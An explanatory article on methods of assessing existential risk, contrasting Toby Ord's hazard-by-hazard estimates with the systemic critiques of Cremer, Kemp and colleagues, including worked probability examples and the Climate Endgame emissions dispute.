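# Hazard-centric and systemic assessment of existential risk

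## The case for assessing one hazard at a time

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of what its future could hold. Researchers usually study it through hazard-centric assessment, in which they list hazards (asteroids, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence) and estimate the danger from each one in turn. Critics think this leaves out a large part of the danger. In their view, catastrophes happen when hazards meet weak points in connected societies, and people's responses can make things worse. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) accused the field's dominant school of ignoring how other disciplines assess risk and of sorting risks into arbitrary categories. The alternative, systemic assessment, considers hazards, social weaknesses and responses together. How much hazard-centric assessment leaves out is an empirical question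 that is hard to answer, because there is no record of past human extinctions to check against.

### The basic terms

Everyone in this debate counts extinction as an existential catastrophe, but they differ on what else qualifies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, which Cremer and Kemp quote, adds any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, counts whatever destroys humanity's long-term potential, including an unrecoverable collapse and an inescapable dystopia. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of a worldwide disaster, whether or not it ends in extinction. A common threshold, given by a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *new infographic based on the precipice any feedback*, is the death of at least 10% of humanity. A pandemic that killed a billion people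 would pass that threshold but would very likely leave humanity able to rebuild.

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. In a river flood, the hazard is the flood itself, and exposure is the people, houses and roads on the flood plain. Vulnerability is whatever makes a given depth of water do more damage to them, such as flimsy walls, a missing warning system or residents who cannot leave unaided. Response is what people do about the flood before or after it comes. It carries its own risk, because a town that raises its levee may send the water onto its neighbour. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, adopted the first three terms in its reports of the 2010s and added response in its sixth assessment.

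Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, write risk as an equation, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability. They call it notional, and the multiplication signs mean only that the parts interact. A second version divides by the ability to cope. Nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, so that ability is zero and the risk becomes infinite, which conveys the stakes but doesn't help rank threats. Exposure helps little either. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, applies the equation to warnings about AI and puts the maximum exposure at all human life from the catastrophe until the sun burns out, which is the same for every threat that could kill everyone. Such threats differ in the hazard and the vulnerability it meets, and the hazard-centric and systemic camps disagree about how far anyone can study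 the hazard without the vulnerability.

### Ord's list

The best-known hazard-by-hazard assessment is Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Its summary table gives his best guess at the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Ord discussed most of the figures in a podcast interview released the month the book came out, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. The forum writer MichaelA (2020) discussed the others in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*.

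| Hazard | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made risks (dystopias, nanotechnology and so on) | 1 in 50 |
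| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All together | 1 in 6 |

The rows add up to about 19%, or 18% if the hazards are independent. One in six is 16.7%, which is close enough given how heavily the figures are rounded. AI makes up more than half the sum, and the last four rows before the total make up 98%. Two of those four are catch-all categories.

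Ord has less evidence for the hazards further down the table. For natural hazards, he can use humanity's survival record. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries, and a species facing a 1% risk of extinction in each of them would have had about two chances in a billion of surviving this long. Ord infers that all natural risk together must be less than about 1 in 2,000 per century. This argument is especially valuable because it covers natural hazards that nobody has discovered yet. It also constrains the estimates for individual hazards. Geologists' figures imply a 1 in 200 chance of a supervolcanic eruption this century, but humanity has lived through many such eruptions, so Ord puts the existential risk fifty times lower.

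No such record exists for new technologies, so Ord relies on judgement for those. He gets his AI figure by multiplying two guesses, a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. He rates engineered pandemics some 300 times as dangerous as natural ones, mainly because a weapon-maker may be trying to kill as many people as possible, whereas natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and killing the host only sometimes helps them do so. For climate change, he looked at models of up to 20°C of warming and found no mechanism that would make the whole planet uninhabitable. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 mostly covers the chance that the models are missing something. He points out that nuclear weapons existed for almost four decades before anyone worked out nuclear winter, the cooling that would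 follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun.

Ord dates a catastrophe to the moment it becomes unavoidable, which may be long before anyone dies. His total estimate of one in six allows for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks. He told 80,000 Hours that it would be about one in three if the world carried on mostly ignoring them.

Ord asks readers to trust only the order of magnitude, and says each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA found even that surprisingly confident, and the wider literature supports his view. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 published probability claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard. In one case, two teams estimated the risk of a pandemic starting from influenza research in which scientists make viruses more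 dangerous to study them. Both teams multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure, but their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

Ord has not substantially revised the list. In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), he restated the figures for climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI and said that "none of them have moved that far". He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, and he saw no clear direction for the other two. In the podcast episode *Toby Ord - Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he called the case for AI risk "less speculative now". When Wiblin (2026) interviewed him in July 2026, his median date for transformative AI, meaning systems capable of taking over the world and at least doubling the pace of science, was 2038. His old calculation gave a similar milestone only a 50% chance over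 the whole century, so his AI figure ought to be above one in ten unless he now thinks humanity is likelier to keep control. He does not appear to have published a new figure.

### Social conditions as risk factors

Wars, weak institutions and bad international relations have no row in the table. Ord brings them in through what he calls risk factors, conditions that raise existential risk without directly causing the catastrophe. To size one, he imagines pressing a button that removes it and asks how far the total risk would fall. As a formula:

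contribution of factor F = P(existential catastrophe) − P(existential catastrophe if F were absent)

Ord does take social conditions into account. His main example is war between great powers. He thinks that if there were no prospect of such a war, countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons, and total existential risk this century would be about a tenth lower. A tenth of his one-in-six total is one in 60, which is nearly 17 times his estimate for nuclear war as a hazard and some 17,000 times his estimate for asteroids and comets. By his numbers, then, most of the danger from great-power war must come through other hazards, presumably AI and engineered pandemics above all.

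Contributions measured this way can add up to more than the total risk, because removing one factor may take away part of what removing another would have achieved. Ord accepts this, but likes the measure because it puts the work of a peace negotiator and an asteroid astronomer on one scale. He also called the idea dangerous. Nearly everything a society values, including good schools, lowers existential risk a little, so people could use the concept to justify what they already want to keep doing. Work on neglected threats might then give way to work on good causes in general.

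### Why take hazards one by one

The positive case for assessing one hazard at a time starts from how hard it is to kill everyone. People live on every continent and many islands, with different food supplies and some stockpiles, and most disasters could never reach them all. The disasters that might do so differ enormously in likelihood: Ord's highest estimate is a hundred million times his lowest. Even if some of his estimates are wrong by a factor of a thousand, a funder who treated all hazards alike would waste most of the money. Beard and colleagues know that many of the numbers are poor, but still insist that setting priorities and trading one risk against another require numbers.

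Expertise is also divided by hazard, for good reasons. People who can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact have no special knowledge of viruses. Scientists only linked an asteroid to the death of the dinosaurs in 1980, and by 2020 astronomers believed they had found every near-Earth asteroid more than 10 kilometres across and about 95% of those between one and 10 kilometres. No general programme of social resilience would have produced that survey. Remedies also depend on the details of each hazard. Ord was surprised to learn that the proposed methods for deflecting asteroids do not work on those large enough to threaten extinction, since an asteroid ten times as wide has a thousand times the mass.

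Ord's own material shows a limit to this part of the case. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war would all cause most of their deaths in the same way, by putting dust or soot into the stratosphere, which would cool the planet and ruin harvests. A way of feeding people without sunlight would therefore reduce all three risks, but someone who assessed each hazard separately could easily undervalue it.

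The third argument, and the most important for this dispute, is that a competent estimate for a single hazard already takes account of the rest of the world. Anyone estimating how likely nuclear war is to end humanity this century has to consider cases where great powers are friendly or hostile and populations are well fed or hungry, and weight each case by its probability. The estimate therefore already includes vulnerability and response. In his 2024 update, for example, Ord judged nuclear risk to be higher because of three social conditions: Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction had pulled out.

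Ord calls the combination of two catastrophes a second-order effect. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are unrelated, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. He finds it hard to see how such combinations would matter unless the first catastrophe makes the second much more likely.

### Two shocks

An example with invented numbers shows when Ord's answer holds. Shock A has a 10% chance of striking in a century. Shock B has a 10% chance if A does not strike and a 30% chance if it does. The chance of extinction is 0.1% if only one shock strikes and 5% if both do.

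| What happens | Probability | Chance of extinction | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shock | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| A alone | 7% | 0.1% | 0.007% |
| B alone | 9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| Both | 3% | 5% | 0.150% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.166% |

An assessor who studies each shock in isolation multiplies 10% by 0.1% to get 0.01% for each, then adds the two for a total risk of 0.02%. The true risk is about eight times as high. Removing either shock would cut it by 94%, leaving only the 0.01% from the other, so A and B are each responsible for 94% of the risk. These shares add up to 188% for the same reason that Ord's risk factors overlap.

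A more careful assessor would follow the third argument and average over whether the other shock has struck. That gives a 0.157% chance that a century includes shock A and ends in extinction, and a 0.159% chance for B. Both figures are correct, but their sum, 0.316%, is nearly twice the true risk because it counts the cases with both shocks twice. Averaging can correct the estimate for each hazard, but the corrected estimates can't simply be added to get the total risk.

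Now suppose that both shocks together are no deadlier than one alone, at 0.1%. At least one shock strikes in only 19% of centuries, so the joint risk falls to 0.019%, slightly below the naive sum. The link between A and B is as strong as before, but it hardly affects the joint risk.

The total risk can also be well above the naive sum when the shocks are not linked. If they are independent at 10% each, and the risk when both occur stays at 5%, the total risk is 0.068%, more than three times the naive sum. Rarity supports Ord's case more than independence does. With independent shocks at 1% each, the numbers Ord uses, the total risk exceeds the naive sum by only about a quarter. But large shocks that humanity survives are not that rare, since the twentieth century had two world wars and the 1918 influenza.

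For shocks of that kind, the dispute depends on how deadly combinations are. In the original example, the naive sum is too low by half when a double shock is eight times as lethal as a single one, and the error grows as that ratio rises. Nobody has measured the ratio for real catastrophes. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he had trouble making such combinations contribute much, and that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk disagreed with him, especially about climate change. He added that few people had tried, and that he was open to seeing the scariest cases anyone could construct.

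## Cremer and Kemp's critique and the framework that followed

Two papers from 2018 had already tried to get beyond lists of hazards. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, treated existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. They pointed out that a hazard that could kill everyone is sufficient for extinction but not necessary, because lesser disasters and slow social failures might add up to the same result. They called these routes "boring apocalypses". They also distrusted neat technical fixes. A government that pays for more vaccine factories may consider pandemics dealt with and leave its weak institutions unchanged.

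In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), Avin, Wintle and colleagues broke each scenario into a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the harm around the world, and a failure to prevent or contain it. In an asteroid strike, for example, the system is the food supply, the mechanism is airborne dust, and the failure is that nobody could deflect the asteroid. This breakdown separates cases that a list of hazards may merge. A pandemic that starts because a country neglected to monitor animal diseases calls for different precautions from one that starts with a laboratory accident, even if the virus is the same.

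Few people took up either scheme at first. In May 2021 Cremer and Kemp counted 24 citations of the paper by Liu and colleagues, compared with 1,046 for two of Bostrom's founding papers together, although Bostrom's were published up to 16 years earlier.

### The target of "Democratising Risk"

Cremer and Kemp published *Democratising Risk* in December 2021 and republished it in an anthology in 2024. Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which is research on existential risk based on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanism holds that it would be good to explore enhanced, posthuman ways of living. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome has the most total well-being, and strong longtermism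 that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now. They noted that, by Bostrom's definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress. They thought few people would agree, and wanted researchers to separate the study of how extinction could happen from the study of its ethics.

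Cremer and Kemp's objections to hazard-centric assessment do not depend on this objection to the ethics, because a total utilitarian can study vulnerability and someone who does not care about posthumans can list hazards.

### Risk and hazard

Cremer and Kemp say that the techno-utopian approach equates risk with hazard. Ord lists supervolcanoes, for example, but a smaller eruption could also be catastrophic if it struck near fragile infrastructure and the damage cascaded. Their other example is solar geoengineering, which means spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to offset global warming. This may look fairly safe on its own, but if a nuclear war, a solar flare or an eruption stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming it had masked would arrive quickly. People would face this "termination shock" while still struggling with the first disaster.

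"Equates" is too strong a description of Ord's view, since his risk factors include social conditions. But the examples do show a weakness in how people choose which hazards to list. They would leave out both a medium-sized eruption and a geoengineering programme, because neither looks able to kill everyone by itself. A careful assessor of nuclear war could include termination shock, but only if they thought of it.

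Cremer and Kemp give no probability for either example and don't explain how either could lead to extinction. A medium-sized eruption that cut cables and closed shipping lanes could do enormous economic damage and still leave almost everyone alive. Termination shock is the better example, because anything that stops the spraying for long enough also causes the warming. The severity would depend on how much warming the particles were offsetting, and nobody is yet cooling the planet this way on any significant scale.

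### Direct risks and indirect factors

Cremer and Kemp also reject Ord's distinction between direct risks and risk factors, because nobody understands society or the Earth well enough to tell them apart. Economists struggle to forecast GDP even a year ahead, and historians can't say whether a single global catastrophe would permanently change humanity's course. A commenter on Cremer and Kemp's Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, who had several criticisms of it, agreed with them on this point and called the distinction crude, since most hazards can cause harm in many ways.

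Cremer and Kemp would ask how much a given process or event raises the overall likelihood of human extinction, and by what plausible routes, given a world's particular weak points and capacity to change. These questions would replace "is this an existential risk?"

The first half of this question is close to Ord's own formula for a risk factor, applied to everything instead of only to social conditions. Both sides could therefore use the same accounts. But Cremer and Kemp's objection also applies to their own question. If society is too complex for anyone to say whether a famine would be a direct or an indirect cause of extinction, it is probably also too complex to say how much the famine would raise the odds. The objection is weaker against the second half, because researchers can trace a route without putting a number on it, and doing so might reveal dangers that nobody would have listed.

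### Speculation and evidence

Cremer and Kemp argue that looking for the single hazard that could kill everyone favours the hazards people know least about, and that a field that works like this "will end up writing science fiction". AI ranks near the top because nobody can yet rule out the more speculative ways it might kill everyone. Climate change ranks lower, although scientists have far more data on it.

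However, good evidence about a hazard doesn't make it more dangerous. Astronomers know a great deal about asteroids, and that knowledge is the reason to rank them low. A poorly understood hazard may deserve a high estimate because nobody can exclude the bad cases. Cremer and Kemp can fairly demand that hazards be treated equally. An assessor who counts mechanisms that nobody has worked out in detail toward the risk from AI should do the same for the wars and famines that might follow from warming.

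They also suggest a minimum standard of plausibility, to keep money and attention away from highly improbable threats. A forum critic objected that a probability cut-off would seem to rule out voting too, since one vote has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of mattering in most US states. The cut-off would also do little to settle the argument about AI, because Ord's 10% estimate is above any threshold people are likely to set, and the disagreement is over whether to believe it.

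### Whether anyone can stop a technology

Cremer and Kemp suspect that the field came to focus on hazards because its leading writers assume nobody can stop technological progress. If dangerous inventions are inevitable, there seems little point in studying who funds them or how to limit people's exposure to them. That leaves differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that they arrive in the safest order. Cremer and Kemp find it unclear why this would be more feasible than outright bans.

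Their main evidence that states can hold back comes from weather warfare. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention prohibited hostile use of such techniques, and further research seems to have dwindled. This is encouraging, but it may be an easy case, because states give up more when they renounce a weapon that promises a decisive advantage.

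A commenter called Rubi thought the passage on differential development was egregious. Cremer and Kemp had consulted more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen as likely sceptics, and Rubi doubted that none had made a case for the policy. Cremer answered that arguments for it exist but lack peer-reviewed evidence, and that the paper could not address every counterargument. Rubi had reasonably wanted it to address only the obvious ones. A single laboratory can speed up work on a vaccine on its own, whereas a ban can fail if one capable country ignores it. Another commenter doubted that the United States, China and Russia would all forgo scientific development without some form of global governance. Stopping one particular use requires less of governments, and many jurisdictions have already banned official use of facial recognition.

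Cremer and Kemp's wider point doesn't depend on bans being easy. Even someone who only wants to change the order in which inventions arrive has to know who funds them and why.

### Remedies that do harm

Response risk, the harm that comes from what people do about a hazard, is the hardest kind of risk to capture in a list of hazards. Cremer and Kemp concentrate on emergency powers, which governments take to protect institutions in a crisis and often keep afterwards. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the act still underpins much of the country's surveillance. The threat of nuclear war also led the country to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, after controlling for the size and severity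 of the disaster.

That study shows a correlation, which may arise because governments take more powers when a disaster is going badly in ways that measures of severity miss. The nuclear example bears more directly on existential risk, since letting one person decide whether to launch could make a mistaken launch more likely. Defenders of this arrangement would answer that being able to decide quickly deters attack, so the net effect is debatable even in this case.

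The most disputed example is Bostrom's essay on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that some future invention might destroy civilisation by default. Bostrom described a remedy in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones while officials monitor the feeds. Cremer and Kemp wrote that he argues for the need for extreme surveillance. Forum critics objected that he recommends it only if the hypothesis is true, which he does not claim to know, and that he discusses the dangers at length. Cremer answered that what matters is how readers perceive the work, and that Bostrom had published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. The critics are right about what Bostrom wrote. Cremer's point is still fair, because response risk depends on what powerful readers do with an idea, but she names no government that has acted on Bostrom's.

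Ord's list includes dystopias, which are one possible result of such policies, but it has no entry for a remedy that makes other hazards worse.

Cremer and Kemp want to make the field more democratic by including a wider range of people and having deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens consider its policy recommendations. They argue that everyone bears the risk and that voters are unlikely to accept plans that might kill many of them. They also cite research that democracies prevent famines and are less prone to war. Rubi complained that they ignored the difficulty of representing future generations, who can't vote. Democratic decisions can also carry response risk. Cremer and Kemp mention complaints that the public is too cautious about nuclear power, and if voters chose to close reactors and burn more coal instead, they would add to climate risk. Assemblies seem better suited to deciding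 which risks are worth taking than to estimating how large those risks are.

### How the field received it

Several forum critics thought the paper covered too much and asserted claims it should have argued for, often with only a citation or two in support. Cremer replied that a critique of a whole approach had to be broad and that people should read the paper as something like a research agenda. This is a good defence of the questions the paper leaves open, but a weaker one of its firm conclusions, such as the claim that hazard-centrism is inadequate for understanding extinction. Despite that claim, Cremer and Kemp say plainly that they want researchers to keep studying hazards and to use other frameworks alongside.

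In the post announcing the paper, Cremer and Kemp said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors through disagreements over it. They said some people, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders, though they did not know whether the fear was justified. One grantmaker replied publicly that the criticisms would not count against the pair or their institutions, and another commenter said that whoever had warned them did not speak for Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field. The philosopher Will MacAskill offered to help find money for more criticism.

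In January 2023 a group of anonymous writers took up the critique in a long forum post, *Doing EA Better*. They claimed that disaster researchers had abandoned the hazard-centric approach decades earlier for a focus on human vulnerability. Documents from the disaster field support only part of this claim. According to Avin and colleagues, the Sendai Framework, a disaster plan that 187 UN member states adopted in 2015, covers many of the human factors behind vulnerability, but its drafters had natural hazards in mind. The UN's disaster-risk office still put hazards first in the title of its 2023 report on global and existential catastrophes, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (described in *What could go wrong?*, an article on lists of possible crises). Disaster researchers seem to have added vulnerability, exposure and response to the study of hazards, as the IPCC did, rather than abandoned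 hazards.

Unlike researchers who study extinction, disaster researchers can also learn how much vulnerability matters by comparing two towns that had the same depth of floodwater but different death tolls.

### Hazard, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) developed the systemic position furthest. Kemp is one of its 12 authors, as is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who, by Cremer's account, had called *Democratising Risk* polemical. Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term "existential risk" because it requires a judgement about which outcomes are as bad as extinction. They instead study global catastrophic risk, including the risks of collapse and extinction.

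Their scheme keeps hazard and vulnerability, and counts much of exposure as part of vulnerability, since things like air travel can turn a local outbreak into a pandemic. Hazards may come from outside human society, like asteroids, or from within it, like nuclear weapons. Amplification makes the final damage much larger than the direct impact. In March 2021 a container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. The stuck ship was the hazard, the world's reliance on one canal was the vulnerability, and the spread of delays through world trade was the amplification. People's responses can also amplify harm. When food prices jump, some countries restrict exports, which usually pushes prices higher.

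Arnscheidt and colleagues picture the world as a ball resting in a valley. The ball rolls back after a small push, but a large enough push sends it over a ridge. It then rolls, without any further push, into another valley representing a state such as global collapse. A more vulnerable world sits in a shallower valley. The picture helps explain why the size of a hazard may be a poor guide to the size of a catastrophe, though they call it vastly oversimplified.

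Latent risk lies dormant until conditions change. Termination shock is one example, because the danger exists from the day people come to depend on the spraying but does no harm until the spraying stops. In another example, survivors of a global collapse might be unable to industrialise again because earlier generations had burned the most accessible fossil fuels. Small, isolated groups might also end up with too few people to cooperate effectively and die out, possibly while still large enough to be genetically viable. A catastrophe could therefore end in extinction without making the whole Earth uninhabitable.

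This is a serious answer to the argument that few disasters could reach everyone, because the first disaster wouldn't have to. But Arnscheidt and colleagues admit that reasoning about life after a collapse is speculative and that complete extinction "remains a high bar". Survivors would also have some advantages, such as metal from ruined cities. Cremer and Kemp's complaint about speculative stories applies to this reasoning as much as it does to AI.

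### Three trends

Arnscheidt and colleagues think vulnerability has probably been rising, for three reasons. The world has become more connected. Air travel grew from two to four billion passengers a year between 2000 and 2019. The world has also become less diverse, with food production relying on a few staple grains, a few companies and a few countries. And people depend more on technology. Most now need modern crop varieties, fertiliser and machinery to eat, and they have fewer alternatives as older methods disappear.

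All three trends have benefits. Trade, for example, lets one region's surplus cover another's failed harvest. But the same links can carry a large failure everywhere. The authors illustrate this with a borrowed thought experiment in which someone ties together 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Each ladder becomes much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. Suppose each loose ladder has a 1% chance of falling in a year, and the tied set has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Tying them cuts the expected loss from one ladder a year to one a century, but raises the chance of losing all 100 in the same year from practically nothing to 1 in 10,000. A long run of fewer small failures would therefore not show that the world had become safer from large ones.

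The numbers in that example are invented, and Arnscheidt and colleagues offer no real ones for the whole world. They "suggest" that the three trends make global catastrophes more likely and potentially worse. That is plausible for failures of food or power supplies, but technologies such as vaccines and surveys that find dangerous asteroids also help protect people against very large shocks. The net effect could differ between hazards, and an assessor would then still have to examine them one at a time.

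### Limits the authors admit

Arnscheidt and colleagues say that their scheme is not a complete causal model. Treating the world as one system can obscure who is responsible for the danger, although 78 fossil-fuel producers account for more than 70% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions and only nine states have nuclear weapons. The scheme also still starts with a hazard, or set of hazards, that strikes with some probability. This is a poor fit for hazards that move slowly or trigger one another, and Arnscheidt and colleagues call for better tools to study both kinds.

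A deeper difficulty is that no one can know the full state of a complex system. A jet engine is complicated, but engineers can largely predict its behaviour from its parts. The global economy changes as people react to it and to one another, and any institution that tries to manage it becomes part of it and may make things worse. Researchers may be unable to agree on the possible outcomes, let alone their likelihood. They can use the scheme to look for weak points in the food supply, for example, but not to calculate what share of the total risk comes from interactions. To improve forecasts, Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest structured ways of collecting expert opinion, so any resulting figure would still depend on judgement, as Ord's figures do.

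## Climate Endgame and the replies to it

In August 2022 Kemp and ten co-authors, several of them prominent climate scientists, applied the systemic method to climate change in *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu et al., 2022). They argued that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes of warming, including worldwide collapse and human extinction, and proposed a programme for studying them. Ord had put the existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000, but they gave no probability of their own.

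### What warming adds

Ord mostly asked whether warming could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, objected that this is a different question from whether warming could lead to extinction. *Climate Endgame* defines "extinction risk" as the total probability that humanity dies out within a given period, from any cause, and an "extinction threat" as anything that makes a plausible and significant contribution to that total.

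An example with invented numbers shows why the two questions can have different answers. Suppose that warming cannot kill everyone by itself. Without warming, nuclear war has a 20% chance of happening this century and a 0.5% chance of ending in extinction if it does. Warming raises the chance of war to 22% and the chance that a war ends in extinction to 1%, because survivors face a harsher climate. The extinction risk from nuclear war then rises from 0.1% to 0.22%. An assessor who counted only deaths from heat and failed harvests would put the risk from warming at zero, although warming has more than doubled the extinction risk from nuclear war. Nearly all of that increase comes from the harder recovery rather than the higher chance of war.

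Kemp and colleagues also define lesser disasters. They reserve "global catastrophic risk" for the chance of losing 25% of the world's population, about two billion people, along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They call a loss of 10%, the more common threshold for a global catastrophe, "global decimation". They chose 10% to mark a loss with historical precedent and 25% to mark one without. They admit that both numbers are partly arbitrary and that "plausible" and "significant" are ambiguous. The ambiguity is a weakness, because nobody can test the claim that warming is an extinction threat without knowing how large a contribution counts as significant.

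### From heat to collapse

Kemp and colleagues expect most deaths to come from famine and undernutrition, extreme weather, conflict, and diseases carried by animals such as mosquitoes. Each of these can set off the others. They sketch these links in a causal-loop diagram, where solid lines mark effects that amplify a change and dotted lines mark effects that dampen it.

Their discussion of food suggests one such chain. Heat ruins the harvest in several major growing regions in the same year. Some governments ban exports to protect their own people, and prices jump everywhere else. Hunger and unrest then weaken already fragile states, which leaves them less able to protect the next harvest, and the loop begins again. Food reserves and trade weaken the loop. Whether it grows or dies out depends on how strong each link is, but the diagram shows only the direction of each link.

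The paper's best-known numbers do not measure those strengths either.

| Finding | Main assumptions | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 billion people live in areas with a mean annual temperature above 29 °C by 2070, against 30 million now | A medium-high scenario for emissions and population, called SSP3-7.0 | Exposure |
| The yearly chance of losses above 10% in the top four maize regions rises from 7% to 86% | Warming of 4 °C instead of 2 °C | Hazard |
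| 50 to 75% of people could face life-threatening heat and humidity by 2100 | An IPCC range | Exposure |
| The hottest areas overlap strikingly with fragile states | High emissions, and states as fragile in 2070 as in 2021 | Exposure and vulnerability |
| 189 of 2,143 papers on climate and health discuss extreme or systemic effects | Papers from 1985 to 2013 | Research attention |

The maize figure comes closest to describing a cascade, because the regions fail together, but it doesn't cover what happens after the harvest. A 10% loss could raise meat prices or cause a famine, depending on reserves, what else people can eat and whether governments keep trading. The map of fragile states adds vulnerability to the assessment. Kemp and colleagues also mark the capitals of nuclear-armed states and high-security pathogen laboratories on it, but putting two dangers on one map doesn't show that either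 makes the other worse.

History provides better evidence that vulnerability matters. Kemp describes two similar droughts that struck the Maya city of Caracol. The city showed few signs of breakdown during one, but the other coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. War and inequality had divided Caracol by then, and this seems to have mattered more than the severity of the drought. Kemp thinks the best study of the modern world so far is a map of 41 studies that trace links from climate change through food shortages to conflict, death and emigration. Richards (2024), who republished the work with colleagues in an anthology, reports that the evidence varies in the places and periods it covers.

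To fill the gap, Kemp and colleagues propose an "integrated catastrophe assessment". Researchers would first use existing studies and expert judgement to map how climate change interacts with other threats, such as new weapons and large eruptions. They would then adapt complex models, including some that economists built to understand the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and run the same set of disaster scenarios through each. For example, they might estimate which regions would run short of food if exporting countries banned food exports. Citizens' assemblies would consider the results, and the IPCC would write a special report on catastrophic climate change, which none of its previous 14 special reports had covered. Kemp and colleagues expect such models to yield only "rough probabilistic guides", but even a rough estimate of how much an export ban worsens the effects of a harvest failure would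 be new.

### The quarrel over emissions

The journal published four letters that October and November. The sharpest, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, concerned emissions. In it, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie agreed that researchers should study catastrophe but denied that they were neglecting it. The most extreme emissions scenario (RCP8.5, later SSP5-8.5) made up about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts, although experts now widely consider it implausible. The three also thought SSP3-7.0 implausible, because it assumes heavy coal use in 2100 and no climate policy. A more plausible high scenario, SSP2-4.5, gives 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. Economists project that warming in that range would cause damage of about 2 to 15% of world GDP, in a world that would probably still be much richer than today's.

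Kemp and colleagues answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that counting scenarios is a poor way to measure how much researchers have studied catastrophe. They are right, because a researcher can use an extreme emissions scenario to study crop yields in 2050 without ever considering famine or war. Kemp also reports a different count, in which fewer than 10% of the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports are 3 °C or above. Both counts can be correct, because climate scientists may have used extreme emissions scenarios too often and still have written little about extreme consequences.

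Kemp and colleagues agreed that emissions as high as SSP3-7.0 or SSP5-8.5 "appear unlikely", but said that strong feedbacks or longer-lasting emissions could still produce the same temperatures. This concession only partly weakens their two-billion figure, because the scenario behind it reaches 2.8 °C around 2070, the midpoint of the range Burgess and colleagues give for 2100. Similar heat could therefore arrive a generation later, and the number of people exposed to it would depend on population growth by then.

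Pielke pressed the point in a longer post, *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?* (2022). *Climate Endgame* said the world was on track for 2.1 to 3.9 °C of warming by 2100, and Pielke traced the upper figure to a study that used emissions data only up to 2015. A newer analysis, which Kemp and colleagues also cited, had an upper figure about a degree lower. Later assessments have mostly supported Pielke. Kemp wrote in 2023 that cheap renewable energy had made the worst emissions scenario increasingly unlikely, though he warned that nobody can forecast energy use a century ahead. The Breakthrough Institute's undated essay *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* goes further and puts most estimates of worst-case warming this century at 3 °C or less. That seems too confident, because uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide leaves some chance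 of more warming.

The essay also criticizes people who used to predict catastrophe at five degrees for now predicting it at three. Kemp and colleagues can fairly reply that their original paper already said modest warming might be enough for catastrophe. But their case then rests mainly on how fragile societies are, where the evidence is thinnest and some of it contradicts them. According to the Breakthrough Institute, deaths per person from climate and weather extremes have fallen at least 25-fold over about a century, while the world warmed by nearly 1.5 °C. A long decline in deaths from ordinary disasters can't rule out a rare global disaster, as the example of the tied ladders showed, but it suggests that wealth and better warnings have so far more than offset any increase in the hazard.

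### Five per cent or one in ten billion

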